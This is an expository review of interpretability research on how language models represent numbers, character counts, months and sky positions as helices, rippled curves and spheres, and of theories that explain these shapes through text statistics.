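A formula with nine terms can fit many patterns, so Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the fitted helix carries the information the model needs. They took a sum such as $a'+b$ and replaced the activation at the first number with the helix's value for a different number $a$. They measured how much this raised the logit of the answer $a+b$, which is the model's raw score before it is converted to a probability, and averaged the result over 100 pairs of sums. For comparison, they repeated the test with the whole activation, its first nine principal components, the circles without the line, and a ninth-degree polynomial in $a$.

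The table gives the largest effect of each replacement at any layer of GPT-J, as a percentage of the largest effect of replacing the whole activation. The first row is addition and the other five are different tasks. For $a$ modulo 2, replacing the whole activation raised the score by only 0.98, compared with at least 5.48 on the other tasks, so small differences in score become large percentages in that row.

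| Task | Helix | Circles only | Nine PCA components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| $a-23$ | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| $a$ modulo 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve $x-a=0$ | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix has 86% of the effect of the whole activation, compared with 74% for PCA. This is a strong result because the 100 activations, one for each value of $a$, could have spanned 99 directions. Each value has only one activation because the number comes before anything else in the prompt that varies.

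Several controls support the helix. It still beat PCA when the researchers fitted it to 80% of the numbers and patched with the other 20%. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no useful effect. Removing the helix directions from the activations hurt addition about as much as removing the whole activation at that layer. The researchers also fitted a helix with period 100 to all numbers that don't end in 3, then projected the missing numbers onto it. Each landed roughly where it should; for example, 93 fell between 89 and 95.

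The helix did worse than PCA on three of the five other tasks: division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving $x-a=0$. The equation is the most informative of these because the model only has to repeat the number it has just read, and the helix still loses about a third of the effect. So the activation contains information about the number's identity that these nine terms leave out. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use a helix for addition and may use additional structure elsewhere.

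To add $a$ and $b$, GPT-J first uses a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, to copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for $a+b$, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. This method is called "Clock" because it resembles turning the hand of a clock. At some layers, the nine-term helix for $a+b$ reproduced the effect of the last token's activation better than 27 principal components did.

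How the models combine the two helices is still unexplained. They could use the identity $\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b$, but the researchers could not isolate that calculation. The evidence that a helix represents the sum was also weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, which may use other methods as well.

### A plain line, or separate digits?

Kantamneni and Tegmark mention two rival accounts of how models represent numbers, and consider the causal support for both limited. Zhu and colleagues (2025) proposed that models encode a number's value along a line. Levy and Geva (2024) proposed that they encode its digits in base 10, on a circle.

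There is good evidence for a line in GPT-J's number representations, but it isn't precise enough for addition. A line fitted to the first 50 principal components of GPT-J's numbers had an $R^2$ of 0.997. When Kantamneni and Tegmark added numbers by adding their positions on this line, fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 were correct, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right. For the numbers 0 to 99, an $R^2$ of 0.997 leaves a typical error of about 1.6, and an error of more than 0.5 rounds to the wrong whole number.

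If we place the numbers 0 to 99 on a line and on a circle of period 10 with the same total variance, neighbouring numbers are about 18 times as far apart on the circle. However, this circle puts 7 and 17 at the same point, whereas the line and a circle of period 100 give them different positions.

Choosing between the helix and the digits is harder because they overlap. The helix terms with periods 2, 5 and 10 depend only on the last digit, so they have the same values for 7, 17 and 97. Five of the helix's eight working coordinates therefore encode the units digit.

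The accounts differ in how they place the tens. A circle of tens digits puts all the numbers from 40 to 49 at one point and 50 at the next, while the helix's circle of period 100 shifts the position a little with each number. In practice the two circles are nearly the same. If each group of ten is placed at the middle of its range, the smooth circle accounts for 97% of the variance of the stepped one, so a representation that fits the helix well also fits tens digits nearly as well.

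GPT-J's mistakes are compatible with both accounts. Of its wrong answers to sums, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. These answers had the correct units digit and a tens digit that was off by one, whereas a noisy line would mostly give answers that are off by one or two. The researchers checked whether the model was failing to carry a ten and found no sign of it. The jump at 100, where a third digit appears, fits the digit account more naturally.

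A patching test could show whether the model stores a tens digit or a smooth position. Replacing the tens part of the representation of 41 with that of 49 should leave the answer unchanged in the first case and shift it in the second.

More recent work has kept the base-10 periods without settling this question. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) builds on findings that Llama-3.1-8B uses circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 for both ordinary addition and sums of months. How a model tokenizes numbers also matters. Gemma-2-9B reads every digit as a separate token, so it has to combine the digits of a number like 47 before it could place the number on a helix. Results from models with one token per number may therefore not carry over to it.

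### The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A model continuing text with a fixed line width must start a new line whenever the next word would not fit. To do this, it has to work out the number of characters since the last line break, because that count, unlike a written number, doesn't appear in the text as a token.

Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and put them back at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the breaks well by the third line. The linear probe mentioned earlier, with an $R^2$ of 0.985, predicted the character count from the activations after layer 1. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, this $R^2$ would correspond to a typical error of about five characters. A set of 150 probes, one for each possible count, also had a typical error of five.

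A linear probe would also succeed on a helix, using only the height. To find the shape, the researchers averaged the layer-2 activations for each count and applied PCA to the 150 averages. The first three components show a curve like a helix, and the next three show a more complicated twist. These six components are the directions mentioned earlier that hold 95% of the variance.

The team had first noticed the count through individual features of a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. Ten features respond to the position in the line, each over its own range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65. The ranges overlap, so at most character counts, two features are active, and their relative strengths locate the count between them. Rebuilding the activations from these ten features alone gives almost the same curve, with slight kinks near each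 feature's direction. This is the tiling described earlier for sparse autoencoders, and here it helped the researchers find the curve.

The researchers ran two interventions to test whether the model uses the curve. When they set the leading components of the averages to zero in one early layer, the model's predictions got much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. As a baseline, they removed random directions.

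The second intervention changed the count itself. In one prompt, the current line was 42 characters long, the limit was 50 and the next word, "aluminum.", needed ten characters, so the model predicted a line break. The researchers subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count $c$:

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a_{\text{original}} - \mu_{\text{original}} + \mu_c$$

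They did this at the last two tokens in three early layers, for a range of values of $c$. Changing only the part within the six-dimensional subspace changed whether the model broke the line. This is direct evidence that later layers use the count in that subspace, although the published test used a single prompt.

### Why a rippled curve keeps 150 counts apart

If a model gave every count its own perpendicular direction, it would need 150 directions for one quantity. If it put all the counts on a single line, they would be crowded together, because activations can't grow without limit. Normalisation makes the crowding worse, because it discards length and keeps only direction.

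When vector length is limited, a curve can hold neighbouring counts farther apart than a straight line can. If no vector may be longer than one, 150 equally spaced counts on a straight line through the origin have neighbours at most 0.013 apart. Around a circle of radius one, neighbours are 0.042 apart.

Going round the circle three times would triple that gap, but then counts 1, 51 and 101 would land on the same point. Adding circles with fewer turns can separate them. If we combine one, two and three turns in three perpendicular planes, with equal radii and every point at distance one from the origin, neighbouring counts are 0.09 apart and no two counts coincide. The curve, whose ripples are the faster turns, now spans six dimensions, but its intrinsic dimension is still one.

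The ripples have a side effect. For two counts separated by an angle $\Delta$ on the slowest circle, the cosine similarity on this curve is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\cos\Delta + \cos 2\Delta + \cos 3\Delta\right)$$

The similarity between the representations of two counts is 1 when the counts are identical, falls to zero when they are about 19 apart, reaches −0.44 at about 31 and returns to zero at 50. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where similarities also fall below zero and then rise again. They call it ringing, after the oscillation that follows a sharp signal.

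They also give a reason to expect such a curve. Suppose we want 150 vectors in a ring, each similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. This is easy in 150 dimensions. The best approximation in fewer dimensions keeps only the leading eigenvectors of the matrix of similarities, which for a ring are sine and cosine waves. Leaving out the higher-frequency waves produces the ringing. In a simulation, 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions each attracted their close neighbours and repelled the rest. These points also settled into a rippled curve.

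The researchers call these curves "optimal" only with respect to that target. They assumed that neighbours should be similar and everything else perpendicular, and they used a ring, although character counts have a beginning and an end. The model's real curve comes close to the prediction. Sine and cosine waves explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components, partly because the features' ranges widen as the count grows.

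A curve made of circles also helps with comparing quantities. An attention head scores pairs of tokens by multiplying their vectors after a linear map. If the current count and the line width were each a single number, the score would be a multiple of their product and couldn't peak where they are nearly equal. On a curve made of circles, a linear map can rotate each circle in its plane, which slides the whole curve along itself. Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that line up each count with a slightly larger line width, so the score is high when the line is almost full. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they give a finer estimate of how many characters remain.

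### What open models reproduce

Outsiders can't inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku, so it matters whether the curve also appears in models that anyone can run. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for it in seven such models, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. The table lists the layer where a linear probe decoded the count most accurately, and the share of the averages' variance that three components explain at that layer.

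| Model | Best layer | Probe $R^2$ | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

In the stronger models, the counts lie in order along a smooth curve. In Llama-3.1-8B, the averages turn in the same direction at 99% of the steps from one count to the next. Dictionary features with overlapping ranges also reappear.

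Other details differ from those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. No probe came close to Haiku's 0.985, the best layers were later, and three components were usually enough, while Haiku needed six. The twist in components 4 to 6 was less consistent. A large share of variance in three components is weak evidence by itself, since Gemma-3-4B has the largest share in the table but the second-worst probe.

All the texts in this study had the same line width, so the number of characters used and the number remaining always add up to 150. The analysis therefore can't show which of the two the curve represents. In the three strongest models, the curve completes a turn in about 155 characters, close to the line width. Testing other widths would show whether that period is fixed or changes with the line width. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem by using texts of different widths.

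T-Tech didn't intervene on the models, but Todd and colleagues later did, in Llama-3.1-8B. They too found the count most readable at layer 5, with an $R^2$ of 0.86, and three components accounted for 96.8% of the variance of the averages. Removing those three directions made the model break lines much further from the correct place at every width they tested, while removing three random directions had little or no effect.

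They also found that an ideal helix accounted for 69% of the variance of individual activations in the relevant three-dimensional space. They trained a small set of added weights to bring the activations closer to that helix, without scoring the model's line breaks. The fit rose to 93%, and the average error in placing breaks fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3.

But copying only the improved helix coordinates into the original model lowered the error only to 12.9, so most of the benefit must have come from other changes that the training made. Llama-3.1-8B needs the directions that contain the curve, but a cleaner helix alone does little to reduce its error.

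The causal evidence for the curve now covers two models, but there is less evidence about how it forms in training. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari followed a small transformer as it learned to break lines in synthetic text of one fixed width. The curve appeared fairly suddenly, when the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Removing the count subspace had no effect early in training but did increasing damage as the curve took shape. This suggests that the curve and its use develop together. The experiment doesn't show whether large models, which learn many other tasks from mixed text, go through a similar transition.

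### Is the scale logarithmic?

People and animals tell small quantities apart more easily than large ones, as if they placed them on a logarithmic scale, where 1 is as far from 10 as 10 is from 100. Language models show hints of this compression. The features for character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku respond to wider ranges as the count grows, and Gurnee and colleagues compare this to number perception in biological brains.

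In GPT-J, the distance between the activations of two numbers also grows more slowly than the difference between the numbers. This is weaker evidence, because circles have the same effect. Two points on a circle can never be further apart than its diameter.

Bassi and Tomar (2026) ran a more direct test in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*. They collected 5,000 texts containing numbers, labelled each number by its order of magnitude (0 for 1 to 9, 1 for 10 to 99, and so on up to 8) and averaged the activations for each label in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. If the models placed numbers on a logarithmic line, the nine averages would lie in order at roughly equal distances. Instead, the averages showed no clear order, the first component held only 40 to 62% of the variance, and reaching 90% took four or five components.

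This is evidence against a clean logarithmic line in these three models, at least for numbers in ordinary text. It doesn't rule out a logarithmic component hidden by other variation. Numbers of different sizes appear in different contexts, such as years, prices and populations, and those differences would also affect the averages. The Gemma models tokenize numbers digit by digit, so a single token may not represent the whole number.

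A linear probe can't easily distinguish a linear number line from a logarithmic one either. The logarithms of the numbers 1 to 100 have a correlation of 0.90 with the numbers themselves, so a probe could predict the ordinary value from a perfectly logarithmic line with an $R^2$ of 0.80. Bassi and Tomar's probes, which predicted the order of magnitude, reached only 0.54 to 0.69 on new data.

The same study found simpler shapes for other quantities. The column number in a table and the nesting depth of brackets each had more than 90% of their variance in one component, while indentation in Python code needed two or three. In Gemma-2-2B, however, bracket depth 0 points in its own direction and depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. One outlier and a tight cluster produce a dominant first component whether or not the cluster is in order, so the bracket figure is weak evidence that the depths are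 ordered.

*Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026), a study of one-layer models, measures the share of variance along the first component and, separately, how well positions along it correlate with the true rank. Using both measures seems a better standard than using variance alone. The bracket result is supported by its share of variance but still needs the rank correlation.

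### A sphere of stars

The shapes so far have an intrinsic dimension of one. Positions in the night sky need two coordinates, like latitude and longitude on Earth, so a faithful map of the sky would be a surface. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) looked for such a surface in seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters, including Mistral Large 2.

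The researchers used 188 objects: 85 bright stars, the 88 official constellations and 15 galaxies, nebulae and star clusters. They put each name into 25 prompts about what lies near it, such as "in star atlases X lies close to", none of which gave coordinates. At each layer, they took the activations at the last token, reduced them to a few principal components and fitted a linear map from these to the objects' true positions on a sphere of radius one.

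To test the map, they left out one object at a time, fitted the map to the others and predicted the missing object's position. At the best layers, the predictions explained 65 to 85% of the variance in every model except gpt-oss-120b, with median errors of 12° to 21°. Random guesses would have a median error of 90°, and a typical constellation has a radius of 10° to 15°. The first eight components were enough to get this result, so it didn't depend on searching thousands of directions. In many models, the only direction stronger than the map's was the one that separates stars from constellations.

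A linear map could recover these positions even if the activations didn't form a sphere, so Berdnikov and Liokumovich also tested two other shapes.

The first was a flat chart. Astronomers give positions as right ascension and declination, the sky's versions of longitude and latitude, and a model could store these two numbers directly. On a flat chart, two stars just either side of the line where right ascension jumps from 360° to 0° are at opposite edges. On a sphere they are neighbours. The researchers modelled the squared distance between the averaged activations $v_i$ and $v_j$ of two objects as a weighted sum:

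$$\|v_i - v_j\|^2 \approx \sum_c \beta_c\,(c_i - c_j)^2$$

Here $c$ ranges over the three coordinates of the sphere and the two of the chart, and $\beta_c$ is the weight of coordinate $c$. Declination is almost the same as one of the sphere's coordinates, so its weight can't be used to distinguish the shapes. The useful chart coordinate is right ascension, and its weight was zero or negative in the first eight components. The sphere's other two coordinates had clearly positive weights.

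The other candidate was a three-dimensional map that includes how far away each star is. If a model used one, an activation's distance from the centre should increase with the star's real distance. But the correlations were weak and varied from model to model. The type of object did affect the distance from the centre, with constellations further out than stars.

It is unclear whether the models use the sphere to answer, because the experiments only read activations. When asked for coordinates directly, the models that reason before answering placed most stars and other non-constellation objects within 1°, much more accurately than the sphere would allow. These models included gpt-oss-120b, in which the sphere hardly appeared. With more general prompts, such as questions about an object's age or discovery, the sphere no longer appeared in the first eight components.

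Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) reanalyze the same activations in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* and dispute the shape. They find that in five of the seven models the activations follow spherical harmonics, the waves that fit on a sphere as sines and cosines fit on a circle. Three harmonics have degree one (the coordinates $x$, $y$ and $z$), five have degree two and seven have degree three. If all of them are present, the surface is a rippled sphere that spreads over as many as 15 directions, much as the character counts spread over six.

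The intrinsic dimension would still be two, since two angles determine the value of every harmonic, but the linear dimension would be well above the three required for an ordinary sphere. Fitting a map to $x$, $y$ and $z$ can't reveal this difference, because it only detects the harmonics of degree one.

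## Why would training produce circles and curves?

Language models learn to arrange the months in a circle without being designed to. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace the circle to a regularity in text: how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on the interval between them. January and February, for example, appear together about as often as November and December. From this they derive the circle and, with a small change, the open curves for years.

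### From word counts to vectors

The derivation applies to word embedding models such as word2vec, which are much simpler than language models. They give each word one fixed vector and learn only from how often pairs of words occur close together. Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ share a short stretch of text. The relevant quantity is

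$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\frac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

It is zero if the two words meet as often as chance would predict. If they meet twice as often, it is 0.67.

Training adjusts the vectors until their inner products approximate this table. When the vectors have a limited number of coordinates, the best approximation comes from the table's leading eigenvectors. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate for every word, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. So predicting the shape of the months means finding the eigenvectors of a twelve-by-twelve table.

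If each entry in the table depends only on the number of months between the two months, counted the shorter way round the year, then each row is the row above it shifted by one place. Such a table is called circulant, and its eigenvectors are always waves.

### Twelve months by hand

Suppose the similarity of a month with itself is 1, and it halves with every month of separation.

| Months apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
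|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity $C$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.016 |

Number the months from 0 to 11 and give month $m$ the value $\cos(30° m)$, a wave that completes one cycle in a year. Multiplying the table by this wave replaces each month's value with a weighted sum over all twelve months:

$$\sum_s C(s)\cos\big(30°(m+s)\big) = \Big[\sum_s C(s)\cos(30° s)\Big]\cos(30° m)$$

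Here $s$ runs over separations in both directions. The sine terms cancel because a month three places ahead has the same weight as one three places behind. The bracket equals 1.98 for every month, so January's value goes from 1 to 1.98, February's goes from 0.87 to 1.72, and April's stays at zero. The wave keeps its shape, so it is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.98.

The matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue. Faster waves work in the same way:

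| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue | Coordinates added | Share of variance | Linear dimension so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 2 | 44% | 2 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 2 | 22% | 4 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 2 | 13% | 6 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 2 | 9% | 8 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 2 | 8% | 10 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 1 | 4% | 11 |

The last wave adds only one coordinate because its sine is zero at every month. Subtracting the mean removes the constant wave, which has the same value for every month.

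With $\theta = 30° m$, the coordinates of a month are

$$\left(r_1\cos\theta,\ r_1\sin\theta,\ r_2\cos 2\theta,\ r_2\sin 2\theta,\ \dots\right)$$

The first pair forms a circle. Each further pair adds two linear dimensions, but the intrinsic dimension stays at one, as it does for the generalized helix of numbers.

In a plot of three components, the third is $\cos 2\theta = \cos^2\theta - \sin^2\theta$, so the loop lies on a saddle, like the rim of a Pringle. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) found that the weekday and month loops in Mistral 7B also bend through a third component, which the usual two-dimensional plots don't show.

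A flat plot also exaggerates how much the distances between months differ. On the circle in this example, July is 3.9 times as far from January as February is, but in all eleven dimensions it is only 1.4 times as far.

Halving at every step is an exponential decline, which can inflate estimates of intrinsic dimension. For vectors of length one, the squared distance is $2 - 2C$, which at short range grows in proportion to the separation in time, so the distance grows as the square root of the separation. If we divided the year very finely and kept all the waves, doubling the radius around a date would take in four times as many dates, and a nearest-neighbour estimator would return two for a curve that needs one coordinate. With only the first few waves, the curve is smooth and the estimate falls to one at short enough distances.

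### A range with two ends

Years don't wrap around, so in a set that runs from 1900 to 1999, the last year isn't next to the first. The similarity between two years can still depend only on the interval between them, but the rows of the table no longer wrap from the last column back to the first.

The eigenvectors are still waves, but they now have to fit between two ends. The slowest wave runs from low values in the early years to high values in the late years, so it puts the years roughly in order. The next has similar values at both ends and values of the opposite sign in the middle. If we plot the second wave against the first, the years form an arch, with the early years at one foot, the middle years at the top and the late years at the other foot. Faster waves bend the arch into more dimensions, again without raising its intrinsic dimension.

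According to the equations of Karkada and colleagues, if the decline is exponential, the slowest wave turns back slightly before it reaches the ends. The ends of the arch then curl inwards, which may be why the years of the twentieth century appear to form a ring in GPT-2.

The variances of the first two components can help distinguish an arch from a closed loop. On an evenly spaced loop, they are equal. On an open range where similarity declines exponentially, the first component has between one and four times the variance of the second, and the ratio is close to one when similarity declines quickly. A large difference therefore suggests an open curve, while equal variances are inconclusive. A more direct test is whether the last value is as close to the first as other neighbours are to each other.

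The ripples in Claude 3.5 Haiku's character-count curve follow from the same algebra. Co-occurrence between words can't be their source, because no word in the text states the character count.

### Tests on Wikipedia and a language model

Karkada and colleagues counted how often pairs of the 25,000 most frequent words occurred together in 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. The table for the months was close to circulant, and an exponential decline fitted it well except for a month's co-occurrence with itself. That exception matters little because it adds the same amount to every eigenvalue, which leaves their order unchanged.

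Storan and colleagues repeated the analysis on a smaller Wikipedia collection of 17 million words. The interval alone explained 87% of the variance among month pairs. The predicted positions in the first four components matched the embeddings with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the labels.

The departures from the theory can also be explained. "May" is also a verb, which pulls its vector off the circle, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when computing the principal components. The curve for historical years has kinks around the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about those years. None of the tests used weekdays, where the difference between workdays and the weekend is an obvious reason for the symmetry to fail.

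In Gemma 2 2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, the months formed a circle and the years an open curve, much as in the word embeddings. "May" stayed out of place in every layer when the prompt was just the name of a month, but when the prompt began "The month of the year is", the distortion faded through the layers. A theory that gives each word one fixed vector can't explain that correction.

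In Gemma, years with the same last digits, such as 1735 and 1835, also had similar activations. This pattern comes from Gemma processing each digit separately, not from historical time.

For word embeddings, this is close to a direct test, because the researchers measured the word counts and predicted the shape from them. But they fitted the rate of decline to the data, and their predictions were usually wrong about the overall size of the coordinates, though not the relative sizes. For Gemma, the evidence is that the shapes look alike. A stronger test would train a language model on text with altered month statistics and check whether its circle changes.

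### Erasing the months' shared occurrences

Karkada and colleagues made that kind of change to the word embeddings. Their abstract describes it as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but in the experiment they edited the table, setting every month-month entry to the value for unrelated words. This is a milder change than deleting sentences because it leaves the counts of months with all other words intact.

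The months still formed a circle in the right order when the embeddings had 1,000 coordinates. The embeddings' inner products were also close to the month-month values that the researchers had erased.

The explanation is that many other words also depend on the time of year. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Suppose word $i$ has a favourite time $t_i$, and its frequency at time $t$ is

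$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\left[1 + g(t - t_i)\right]$$

where $g$ is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. If words occur independently once the time of year is fixed, averaging over the year gives

$$P(i,j) = P(i)\,P(j)\left[1 + K(t_i - t_j)\right]$$

where $K$ measures how much the two seasonal patterns overlap. It depends only on the interval between the favourite times. The regularity that the first derivation assumed now follows from a hidden variable, the time of year.

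The hidden variable also explains why the circle is hard to erase. Each seasonal word strengthens the same yearly wave, so the wave's eigenvalue grows in proportion to the number of such words. The edit changes 144 entries out of 625 million and hardly moves an eigenvector that thousands of other entries contribute to. An embedding with 1,000 coordinates has to drop most of the table's detail, but it keeps the large shared patterns.

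To check this, the researchers built embeddings from only the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again with the month-month entries erased, and the circle reappeared. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months had no clear order. They had chosen the seasonal words by ranking how strongly each word's association with the months follows a yearly cycle, so the selection partly explains why those words worked. But adding more randomly chosen words also reduced the error, though more slowly.

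### Symmetries other than a shift

The twelve ways to shift every month by the same number of places form a symmetry group, a set of moves that one can combine and undo. Storan and colleagues extend the derivation to groups in general. They prove that if applying the same move to both words in a pair never changes their entry in the table, the embedding coordinates come in blocks, and a move mixes coordinates only within a block. These blocks are called irreducible representations, and for calendar shifts they are the cosine-sine pairs. The group determines which blocks are possible, while their sizes depend on the text.

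Their new example is the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. The symmetry combines transposition, which shifts all the notes by the same interval, and inversion, which exchanges major and minor chords. Making the table of chord co-occurrences obey this symmetry exactly preserved 82% of its variance, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords kept nearly as much. The theory predicts two interleaved circles, one for major chords and one for minor. The embeddings matched this prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.98, and the chords followed the circle of fifths, an order musicians already use.

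For the stars, the same theory predicts the spherical harmonics at issue in the dispute over the sky sphere. Storan and colleagues also looked for the pattern's source in text. In four stargazing guides totaling 131,000 words, the embeddings matched the true sky positions with a cosine similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. The match is weaker evidence than it looks because they chose these four from 24 astronomy books for having co-occurrences that tracked distance in the sky. The 17-million-word Wikipedia collection showed almost no such relation. If text statistics produced the sphere in language models, they probably came from a narrow kind of writing.

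### Correlated features in too little space

A second account starts from superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) mostly studied features that are rarely active and unrelated to each other. Overlap between the directions of such features adds harmful noise, so training spreads the directions apart. That doesn't explain why neighbouring months would end up close together.

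Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that overlap can help when features are correlated. They gave a small network a list showing which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia. The network had to compress the list into fewer numbers and then rebuild it. Before a bias and a threshold, the rebuilt value for word $i$ is

$$\|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i} (w_i\cdot w_j)\, f_j$$

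where $f_i$ is 1 if the word appears and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the word's direction. The sum is the interference from other words. If "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, overlapping directions let the presence of one help to rebuild the other.

When the model had 1,000 numbers to represent the 10,000 words, its directions for the months formed a circle. PCA of the original word lists also gave a circle, so the correlations in those lists already contain the shape before any training.

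Whether a network keeps this shape depends on how many dimensions it has. In a simpler experiment with twelve artificial features whose correlations follow a cycle, the network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, it represented them as pairs of opposite directions and used the threshold to remove the interference. With twelve, it gave each feature its own direction, perpendicular to the others, so the features no longer formed a circle.

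Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favours the correlated arrangement. The squared weights sum to about 10,000 if all 10,000 words have full-length directions, but to about 1,000 if the words are projected onto 1,000 shared directions.

In both accounts, the circle comes from correlations between words, but they differ on whether it needs a shortage of space. In the theory of Karkada and colleagues, the circle appears even if there are as many coordinates as words, because training rewards inner products that match the co-occurrence table. In the network of Prieto and colleagues, training rewards rebuilding each word, and the circle lets the network do this with fewer coordinates. A language model is trained to predict the next token, which is neither of these tasks. Comparing language models that differ only in width and weight decay could show whether a lack of space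 contributes to their circles.

### Distance along the curve

Modell and colleagues ask what distances on such a curve mean. They treat a concept as a set of values with a distance between any two, such as the number of days between two dates. They first hypothesize that each value has its own point in activation space and that the mapping between values and points is continuous in both directions. Under this hypothesis, a cyclic concept must form a closed loop and a range with two ends must form an open curve, but either can be bent and stretched.

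The second hypothesis is about nearby values only. It holds that the cosine similarity between two representations is a smooth, falling function $g$ of the squared distance $d^2$ between their values. For vectors of length one, and for small $d$,

$$\|u - v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u,v) \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2$$

so the length of a short step is $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times the distance between the values. Adding up many short steps gives their theorem: length along the curve is proportional to distance in the concept. Straight-line distance across the bends is not.

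If the exponential decline in Karkada and colleagues' theory continues to arbitrarily small distances, it has a sharp corner at zero, which violates the second hypothesis. The two theories are compatible only if something smooths that corner, such as keeping only a limited number of waves.

In an embedding model from OpenAI, the estimated length of curve between two dates had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between them. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century were in almost perfect order along the curve but unevenly spaced. When Modell and colleagues replaced the year with $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, because GPT-2 came out in 2019, the correlation rose to 0.99. On that scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 takes up 4.6 times as much of the curve as the decade from 1900 to 1910.

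The researchers chose the logarithmic scale after the plain one failed, so this fit needs to be tested on other models with other release dates. The fit also conflicts, at least for GPT-2, with the assumption that only the interval between years matters. The distances usually matched only after the researchers projected the activations onto a few dimensions.

Modell and colleagues also suggest why a curve might be useful. The next layer reads activations through linear maps. If the values lie on a straight line, a linear map can compute only functions that keep rising or keep falling, so it can't pick out values near the middle. It can do this if the line bends so that the activations also contain the square of the value. On this view, training could favour bends because later layers need them, even if word counts contributed nothing.

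### Arches from any smooth similarity

The algebra behind these circles and arches requires almost no assumptions about language. If items have an order and their similarity falls smoothly with distance along it, the leading components tend to be waves that vary slowly along that order. Statisticians have seen these arches for decades in archaeology, in ecology and in psychology, where they are called the Guttman effect.

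Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, analysed the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives in 2005. They measured the distance $d$ between each pair of members by how often the two disagreed, compressed the larger distances with the formula $1 - e^{-d}$ and applied multidimensional scaling. The plot showed two horseshoes, one for each party.

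To explain the horseshoes, they built a model in which politicians stand at equal intervals on a straight line from left to right. Multidimensional scaling would recover the line from exact distances, but it produces a horseshoe from the compressed distances, which are accurate only for close neighbours. The curve comes from similarity levelling off at long range, not from the politicians' positions in the model.

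Neuroscientists face a related problem when they apply PCA to activity over time. The appendix of *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* describes neurons that all produce the same single bump of activity, with small random differences in timing. PCA turns their activity into a series of components that look like faster and faster waves, although no neuron oscillates. Shinn calls such patterns phantom oscillations. In *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's work, Dyer and Kording (2023) warn that the intuitive reading of a PCA plot can mislead.

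The curve in a PCA plot of a language model's activations is real. PCA only rotates the activations and drops some directions, so it can't bend a straight line into a curve. An arch shows that the values are in order and that their similarity levels off with distance. But many processes could produce such similarities, so the arch is weak evidence for any one of them. It doesn't show that the model treats each wave as a separate quantity, that the two ends meet, or that later layers use the curve.

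The relative sizes of the waves are more informative, because a smooth decline in similarity doesn't determine them. In the twelve-month example, the second pair of waves has half the variance of the first. If similarity instead fell by a constant amount each month, reaching zero at six months, the second pair would have no variance.

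## Does the model calculate with the weekday and month circles?

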